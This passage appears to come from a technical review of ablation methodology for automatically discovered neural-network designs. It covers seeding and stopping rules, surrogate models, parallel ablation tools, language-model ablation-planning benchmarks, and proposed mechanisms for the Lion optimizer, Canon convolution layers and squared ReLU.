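Jain and Linares's audit saves runs by trying a second seed only when the first gives no clear loss, so it accepts some decisions on one run. If an edit does nothing and the altered design is as noisy as the baseline, a single run will still be worse by at least one standard deviation about 16% of the time, and the audit will keep the edit. Among 20 inert edits, about three would appear to contribute.

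Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of seeds and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With two batches, the chance is about 8%, or about 5% if each test uses the 3% level. The researcher has to choose the stopping rule before seeing any scores.

### Surrogates and shorter runs

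A surrogate needs no new training runs. Wan and colleagues recovered most of their findings from 200 architectures, although the scores for these came from another surrogate. Agent searches add another difficulty because the list of possible components grows during the search.

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) added a surrogate to Karpathy's *autoresearch*. A language model identifies adjustable features of the training script and proposes settings for them. The surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts each candidate's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The system then trains the candidate with the highest expected improvement. When progress stalls, the language model can add new features. From the same starting point, this system reduced the loss 2.4 times as much as the ordinary agent loop did.

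Suppose such a search adds a feature at trial 60 and keeps it from then on. Every run without the feature comes from the first 59 trials, and every run with it may also include other improvements found later. The surrogate then can't separate the feature's effect from the effects of those improvements. A few extra runs with the feature switched off would correct this.

Yu and colleagues list seven retained changes and give a single figure, without a range, for each one's contribution. The figures run from 0.0275 bits per byte for a memory of short word patterns to 0.0048 for the Muon optimizer. The list includes squared ReLU, which Karpathy's script already used by default. Unless the search started from a different script, the figure for squared ReLU can't be a gain from the search's edits. Removing each of the seven changes in turn, with three seeds, would take 21 five-minute runs, or less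 than two hours.

Shorter proxy runs also save time. If the Primer ablations ran for seven hours, like the longest search trials, the two studies would take 294 hours instead of 1,008. But according to So and colleagues, the ordinary Transformer's perplexity after seven hours is still about 10% above its 24-hour value. That gap is about three times the benefit of the convolution, so a component that acts mainly late in training could easily appear to have no effect.

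The number of runs a study needs also depends on whether it judges a method by the average score of its trials or by the best one. In Fostiropoulos and Itti's comparison, the best score settled after about 20 trials on one difficult dataset, while the average needed more than 50. On an easier dataset, the average settled first. Using the best score can therefore reduce the number of runs, but it favours components whose scores vary more, because they are more likely to produce a lucky result.

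### Running the versions in parallel

A search usually has to wait for earlier results before choosing the next trial. In a leave-one-out study, a researcher can list every version before training starts, so all the runs can happen at once. With 60 machines, the agent example takes five minutes instead of five hours, using the same amount of compute.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues built AutoAblation to run ablation studies. The user writes one function that builds the model and another that trains it, then lists the layers or modules to remove. The software generates the altered models and gives each machine a new one as soon as it finishes the last, so a slow model doesn't delay the rest. In a study that removed modules from Inception-v3, an image classifier, the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of machines.

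Fostiropoulos and Itti's software, ABLATOR, also saves the state of every trial and resumes those that fail for a temporary reason. They used it to train 2,337 models on 11 tabular datasets, varying 21 choices about the model, its training and the data preparation. Setting up the experiment took them less time than writing the section of the paper about it. They trained about 212 models per dataset, whereas a full factorial would need about 2.1 million per dataset even if each choice had only two options.

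Running experiments in parallel can introduce errors. If each run has a time limit and several runs share a machine, one version may complete fewer training steps because the others slowed it down. To guard against this when they retrain a candidate with new seeds, Jain and Linares exclude any run whose best training loss is more than twice that of the original. This could also exclude a run that failed because the design is unstable, which would make the design look more reliable than it is. Repeating the same seed on an idle machine would show whether the failure came from sharing the machine or from the design.

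### How well language models plan ablations

Planning takes little compute compared with training, but a bad plan wastes runs. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) gave language models the text of 83 machine-learning papers up to the end of the method section and asked for five ablations per paper. They compared the proposals with the ablations the papers reported. In a second task, models read 350 complete conference submissions and proposed two missing ablations for each, which had to match the reviewers' requests.

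Averaged over both tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the expected ablations, and 33% of its proposals were correct. Ten doctoral students tried the first task, each on one paper, and scored 0.66 on a combined measure of these two rates, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The students did better mainly because they proposed fewer unnecessary experiments.

Ablations that a paper doesn't include can also be useful, so Abramovich and Chechik also examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand. Of these, 58 matched the paper's own ablations and seven others were valuable. If every proposal cost the same to run, the remaining 40 would use 38% of the budget.

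The models were better at proposing removals than modifications. The modifications they proposed often changed a hyperparameter value instead of replacing a component with a meaningful alternative. They also tended to propose a fixed number of experiments without putting the most informative ones first. Running a model as an agent, with tools and several steps, gave no improvement over a single prompt.

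An agent's search has already recorded every edit that led to its design, so a short script can plan the removals. The difficult decisions are what to replace a removed component with, which components to group, and which to test first. These decisions are similar to the tasks on which the models did worst.

*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets an easier problem, in which the model is told which component to test and only has to design the experiment. Experts rated the designs out of five, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, while human experts averaged 4.80. The gap was widest on whether the proposed experiment matched the paper's main setup. If the setup differs, the ablation measures more than the effect of removing the component. An automatic judge gave the model and the experts almost identical scores, so a language model that checks its own plans could miss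 such a mismatch.

Both benchmarks used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which ran the agents that discovered Context-First DeltaNet. Newer models may plan better, but their performance can also vary from run to run. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how agents collect causal evidence and act on it, and repeats some tests unchanged. Between the first and second runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's "fix rate" fell from 50% to 35%, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 50% to 59%. An agent that chooses which ablations to run may produce a quite different plan the second time.

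Jain and Linares avoid some of these problems because their audit follows fixed rules instead of asking the language model for a plan. But before each experiment in the search, the model must state how it expects the edit to work and what result would count as a failure. These predictions require no extra training runs, and they give a later ablation a specific claim to test.

### Which designs to explain

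Explaining every successful design from a large search can take far more compute than the search itself. Xu and colleagues counted 105 successful designs among 1,773 trials. If each design has five components to remove, a leave-one-out study with three seeds takes 1,575 runs. The search used models with 20 million weights, but the researchers judged success on models with 340 million. If the study used the larger models and the same amount of text per run, it would take about 15 times as much compute as the search.

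Many of these designs inherited components from one another. A researcher could start with a component that many of them share and remove it from a few designs that otherwise differ a lot. If they all perform worse without it, the component is probably useful throughout the family. If the effect varies, those designs are worth studying in more detail. Removing one shared component from the five finalists takes 15 runs with three seeds per design, plus runs of the unaltered designs.

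Before running any ablation, a researcher should check that the gain is real, since otherwise there is nothing to explain. Training the baseline and the discovered design with ten new seeds each takes 20 runs, a third as many as the leave-one-out study in the agent example. Algebra, which settled the question about Primer's layer normalization, takes no training runs.

The value of an explanation depends on how people will use the design. The two Primer studies would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations if they used the chips as efficiently as the search did. That is less than 1% of the computation Primer needs to match the Transformer with 1.9 billion weights. If the studies made one such training run 1% more efficient, they would save more computation than they used. David So and colleagues used their studies to drop the shared projection for queries and keys from the Primer model of that size.

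A recipe for a model that trains in five minutes and won't be used again is rarely worth the same effort. If the goal is only simpler code, it may be enough to remove all the doubtful edits together and retrain with a few seeds. Someone who wants to borrow one idea needs to test it by adding it to their own system (an insertion study), but can leave the rest of the design unexplained.

Some components deserve a test even if the average score gives no reason to suspect them. One is the safety filter in the docking problem, which was not a candidate for removal in the audit. When a failure could damage a spacecraft, the possible loss justifies a few runs to find out what each safeguard does.

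## Why do the parts that matter work?

An ablation can show that a design needs a part without showing what the part does during training. Researchers have proposed explanations for three such parts: Lion's update rule, Primer's convolutions, and squared ReLU.

An explanation written after a result nearly always fits that result, because its author already knew the result. It deserves more confidence if it correctly predicts something new. The author can use it to build a different design and test whether the design behaves as expected, or name a setting where the part should stop helping and check whether it stops helping there.

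### Lion: a loss minimised inside a box

The ablation of Lion showed that its two averaging factors matter, but not what the whole rule achieves. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, a 2023 paper by a different team (Chen, Liu and colleagues), showed that Lion minimises the training loss under the constraint that every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. Weight decay therefore sets the range of weights in which Lion looks for the lowest loss.

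Half of this result takes one line of algebra. Lion's update, with learning rate η and averaged gradient c, is the same as:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w + ηλ · (−sign(c)/λ)

As long as ηλ is below 1, the new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and one edge of the box. A weight inside the box therefore stays inside, and if a weight is outside, its distance from the box shrinks to at most 1 − ηλ times its previous value at each step.

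The other half is harder, because the loss can rise from one step to the next even when training is going well. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a related quantity that falls steadily inside the box, provided the steps are very small:

H = f(w) + a · Σ (|mᵢ| + λ · wᵢ · mᵢ)

Here f is the training loss, m is Lion's stored average of the gradient and a is a positive constant. Inside the box, λ · wᵢ is between −1 and 1, so no term of the sum can be negative. H is therefore never below the loss, and it equals the loss when m is zero. Minimising H also minimises the loss. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.

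This theory leads to a prediction about weight decay that the ablation did not. If weight decay keeps the weights inside a box, the final training loss should stay the same as λ increases until the box is too small to contain the best weights, and then rise. If weight decay were a penalty on large weights, as people usually think of it, even a very small λ would raise the loss a little. On a test problem with the loss (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂², the best x₁ is 1.5, so the loss should start to rise at λ = 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and it did at roughly that value. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 also had a threshold, at λ = 0.56.

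The researchers also trained a classifier with λ = 10 and found every weight within ±0.1 after about 200 steps. This is a weaker test, because the algebra guarantees that the weights end up in that range.

### What the box leaves unexplained

The theory describes the problem Lion solves but doesn't explain why Lion's way of solving it should beat AdamW. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) links AdamW, like Lion, to a limit on the largest weight, so that limit alone can't explain the difference between the two optimizers.

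The theory also explains little about Lion's second averaging factor, which the ablation found to be important. In the theory, Lion solves the same constrained problem with or without the extra weight that this factor gives to the current gradient. The extra weight adds a second term to the rate at which H falls, which suggests faster training, but the theory doesn't predict how much faster.

In many training runs the weights may never reach the edge of the box. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that if ηλ is at most 1/(2K), where K is the number of steps, and the weights start in the inner half of the box, they never get more than three quarters of the way to the edge. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives typical Lion settings of λ around 0.1 and η around 0.00001. With those values, ηλ is small enough for any run of up to 500,000 steps.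 Weight decay still pulls the weights towards zero in such a run, but the constraint has no effect.

An experiment could test whether weight decay helps by pulling weights toward zero or by constraining them to a box. In a setting where the weights reach the edge of that box, a researcher would turn weight decay off and clip every weight to the same box instead. If the constraint is what helps, performance should not drop.

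Chen, Liu and colleagues used their theory to build new optimizers. They replaced Lion's sign function with others from the same mathematical family, which changes the shape of the region that contains the weights. One version, for example, limits the total length of the weight vector instead of its largest entry. In real networks, the weights stayed within the new limits, as predicted. However, the theory didn't predict which version would train best. The sign function did best on an image Transformer and a language model, but the order reversed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The researchers suggest that the sign function suits Transformers because the original search used them. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it remains untested until someone repeats the search on convolutional networks.

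The same theory covers Muon, an optimizer that other people designed by hand. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that Muon with weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch any vector, again to 1/λ. Muon was among the fastest optimizers in the comparison by Wen and colleagues, but it existed before this analysis, so its success doesn't test the theory. *LionMuon* (2026) analyses a newer optimizer in the same terms. This optimizer alternates between Lion's and Muon's update rules, so the weights move within Muon's smaller region at some steps and Lion's larger box at others.

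A rival explanation is that Lion works because it limits the effect of noise. Since it uses only the sign, a few training examples with extremely large gradients can't throw the weights far off course. This explains an advantage over plain gradient descent better than one over AdamW, which also limits the size of its steps. It also doesn't fit well with the finding that Lion's lead over AdamW grew with larger batches, which have less noise.

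Chen, Liu and colleagues admit that they lack an intuitive picture of how Lion moves, and they don't know whether it is a coincidence that a random search found a rule with such a tidy theory.

### Convolutions: passing information to the next word

So and colleagues found that convolutions on the queries, keys and values helped, but they did not propose a mechanism. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, proposes one that starts from a simple recall task. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the model should predict B. Attention can find the first A, but that position contains no information about B, because no position can use later words. An ordinary Transformer therefore needs two layers. The first copies A into B's position, and the second finds the copy and reads out B. A convolution on the keys does the copying by itself, because the key at B's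 position already includes part of A's.

If this is right, one layer with a convolution should match two layers without one. Allen-Zhu tested this on a task that requires copying 500 tokens. A single layer without a convolution needed vectors of at least 128 numbers. Two layers succeeded with 16, and so did one layer with a convolution.

The convolutions in these experiments are *Canon layers*. Each takes a weighted sum of a position's vector and the three before it, with separate weights for every channel, and adds the result to that position's vector. Canon layers can go in four places in a block: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward part; and inside the feed-forward part. Primer's convolution is similar to the one on the queries, keys and values. Allen-Zhu took the idea of short convolutions from linear-attention models such as Mamba, and learned of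 Primer only after releasing the first version of the paper.

Ordinary text exercises many skills at once, so Allen-Zhu trained small models on five artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In the task for reasoning depth, the text lists links between items in shuffled order, and the model has to name the item k links after a given one without writing down the steps. An ordinary Transformer scored almost zero at four links, but adding Canon layers in all four places raised its score to above 50% even at eight links.

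In a harder version of the task, each link took up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four positions a Canon layer covers. The ordinary Transformer failed, but the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 links. So copying the previous token can't be the whole mechanism. Allen-Zhu interprets this to mean that Canon layers build better summaries of names several tokens long, which attention can then match. Convolutions in successive layers also reach further back than a single one.

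Changing the convolution's weights narrows down why it helps. Fixed random weights still gave large gains, so the network doesn't need to learn a particular filter. But using the same few fixed weights for every channel can make the model worse, probably because the output no longer indicates which neighbour a piece of information came from. An ablation that only removed the convolution would not have shown either result.

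The explanation also predicts that convolutions can partly replace positional encoding, which helps attention find nearby words. Models without positional encoding usually do badly, but adding Canon layers raised them to about the level of models that have it.

### Where convolutions should stop helping

A network that already mixes neighbouring tokens in some other way should gain less from Canon layers. A later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested this on models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens. The table shows how many points Canon layers added to the average score on 13 benchmarks.

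| Architecture | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Gated linear attention | +2.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Mamba2 | 0.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

The last three architectures already have a short convolution after their input projections, so the table measures the effect of adding Canon layers in the other three places. Gated linear attention has the simplest memory of the three, which fades old contents and adds new ones. Gated DeltaNet also corrects what it has stored, and Mamba2 has a more elaborate update. Allen-Zhu argues that the extra machinery in these two mostly passes information between neighbours, so they have less to gain from Canon layers.

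The averages are mostly consistent with this, but Mamba2 at 3 billion weights gained as much as gated linear attention. At 8 billion, the differences among the three are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each configuration ran at only two or three learning rates and the table uses the best score on each benchmark.

A more specific prediction did better. If Gated DeltaNet's advantage over gated linear attention comes from local mixing, adding Canon layers should remove it. Allen-Zhu had already seen this happen in models with fewer than 100 million weights. In the large models, Gated DeltaNet led by 0.4 to 1.1 points without Canon layers. With them, the gap was at most 0.3 points at any size, and the two training curves almost coincided. The small models were less useful for predicting Mamba2's results. Gated DeltaNet had gained least from Canon layers in the small models,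 but Mamba2 gained least in the large ones.

The Transformer row is harder to interpret because those models also apply positional encoding to only a quarter of the usual dimensions. The gain is the combined effect of both changes. All of this evidence comes from one researcher, so an independent replication would add a lot.

Canon layers mix only neighbouring tokens, but they improved recall over long distances. Allen-Zhu gave each model five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asked for one of them. With 4,000 tokens of text, Canon layers raised the accuracy of the Transformer with 1.3 billion weights from 39.8% to 93.1%. They generally helped gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet too. Better summaries of names would make the names easier for attention to find, which could explain the Transformer's gain, but the reduced positional encoding may also have contributed.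 Linear models still did worse than Transformers. With 2,000 tokens of text, they reached 73% at most, with or without Canon layers, whereas both 8-billion-weight Transformers scored above 97%.

The gain in reasoning depth remains untested at this scale. Nearly every model did no better than guessing on questions that required two steps, such as finding the birth year of someone born in the same year as another person, so the results can't show whether Canon layers improve this skill.

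### Squared ReLU: gates, zeros and flat regions

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why squared ReLU works, but the evidence for each is limited. David So and colleagues believe it works because it is similar enough to ReGLU to provide the benefits of a gate with fewer weights.

Consistent with this, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, trained language models of the same size with the same recipe and found that squared ReLU performed about as well as two gated functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU. But the three functions may perform similarly for different reasons.

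A stronger test would compare four versions of a network at equal size, each trained with several seeds: one with neither squaring nor a gate, one with squaring, one with a gate, and one with both. If squaring works because it acts like a gate, adding both should help little more than adding either one. *Q-Sparse* (2024) already combines squared ReLU with a gate, although the purpose there was to produce more zeros.

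The second explanation is based on the zeros. In a network with squared ReLU, most units have little or no effect on any given word. Zhang and colleagues could ignore close to 90% of them and lose less than 0.1% in performance. Ignoring them saves computation when the model is in use, but this doesn't show that sparse activity makes the model learn better.

Several results suggest that the zeros squared ReLU produces don't improve learning. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2, which doesn't use any form of ReLU, can also do without about 70% of its units and lose only roughly 1% in performance, so sparse activity isn't unique to squared ReLU. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports that switching to squared ReLU left accuracy about the same while zeros became common during training. The paper calls this a side-effect and doesn't explain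 it. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) comes closest to a direct test because it changes the sparsity itself. Shifting the point where ReLU switches on produced up to 90% zeros, with performance similar to ordinary ReLU. If zeros improved learning, more of them should have helped. But the models in that test had already finished their main training, so zeros might still matter earlier.

*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposes a third explanation, that training may find better solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The paper uses this idea to derive a function like squared ReLU but shifted to the left, so that it becomes positive at a lower input. The paper offers the theory as a "potential explanation" for the gain in Primer, but that gain was already known, so the theory has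 to be tested on something else, such as the shifted function. If flatness is the reason, the shifted function should lead to flatter solutions than plain ReLU does, and the loss should improve along with the flatness. A lower loss without flatter solutions would count against the theory.

### Is a list of useful parts enough?

An engineer may not need any of these explanations. If a part has improved every model people have tried it in, that is a good reason to use it in the next one. So and colleagues recommended Primer-EZ based on ablations alone, and people have since trained much larger models with squared ReLU while researchers still disagreed about why it works. Two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, have short convolutions in their attention layers. A wrong explanation can also do harm, since someone who believed that squared ReLU works by producing zeros might spend months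 making a network sparser without improving its quality.

A list of parts covers only the conditions in which someone tested them. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to Mamba2 with 1.3 billion weights, the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, stayed 2 to 3 points lower throughout the second half of training. A reader couldn't predict this from a list that includes "short convolutions". The explanation would let a reader predict that Mamba2 has little to gain, but not that its score would be lower.

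An ablation can also miss a useful part. In models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. A researcher with only those runs would have concluded that the layers had no effect. Allen-Zhu kept them because they had worked on the artificial tasks, and their benefit became visible with at least ten times as much text from a better dataset.

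Knowing the mechanism also lets someone calculate the effect of a change before making it. For example, Lion works well with a weight decay of 0.6, and someone who knows about the box can work out that this setting allows weights up to about 1.67 and that doubling the weight decay would halve the limit.

This only works for predictions that have passed a test. The theory of Lion gives the right limit on the weights, but it would not have predicted that the sign function does worse on ResNet-50. But testing an explanation can take much less compute than testing a part at full size. Each of Allen-Zhu's runs on the artificial tasks took between 10 and 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for a model with 8 billion weights. A team that can do only a few large runs could use small ones to find where a part ought to fail, then check that case with a large one.
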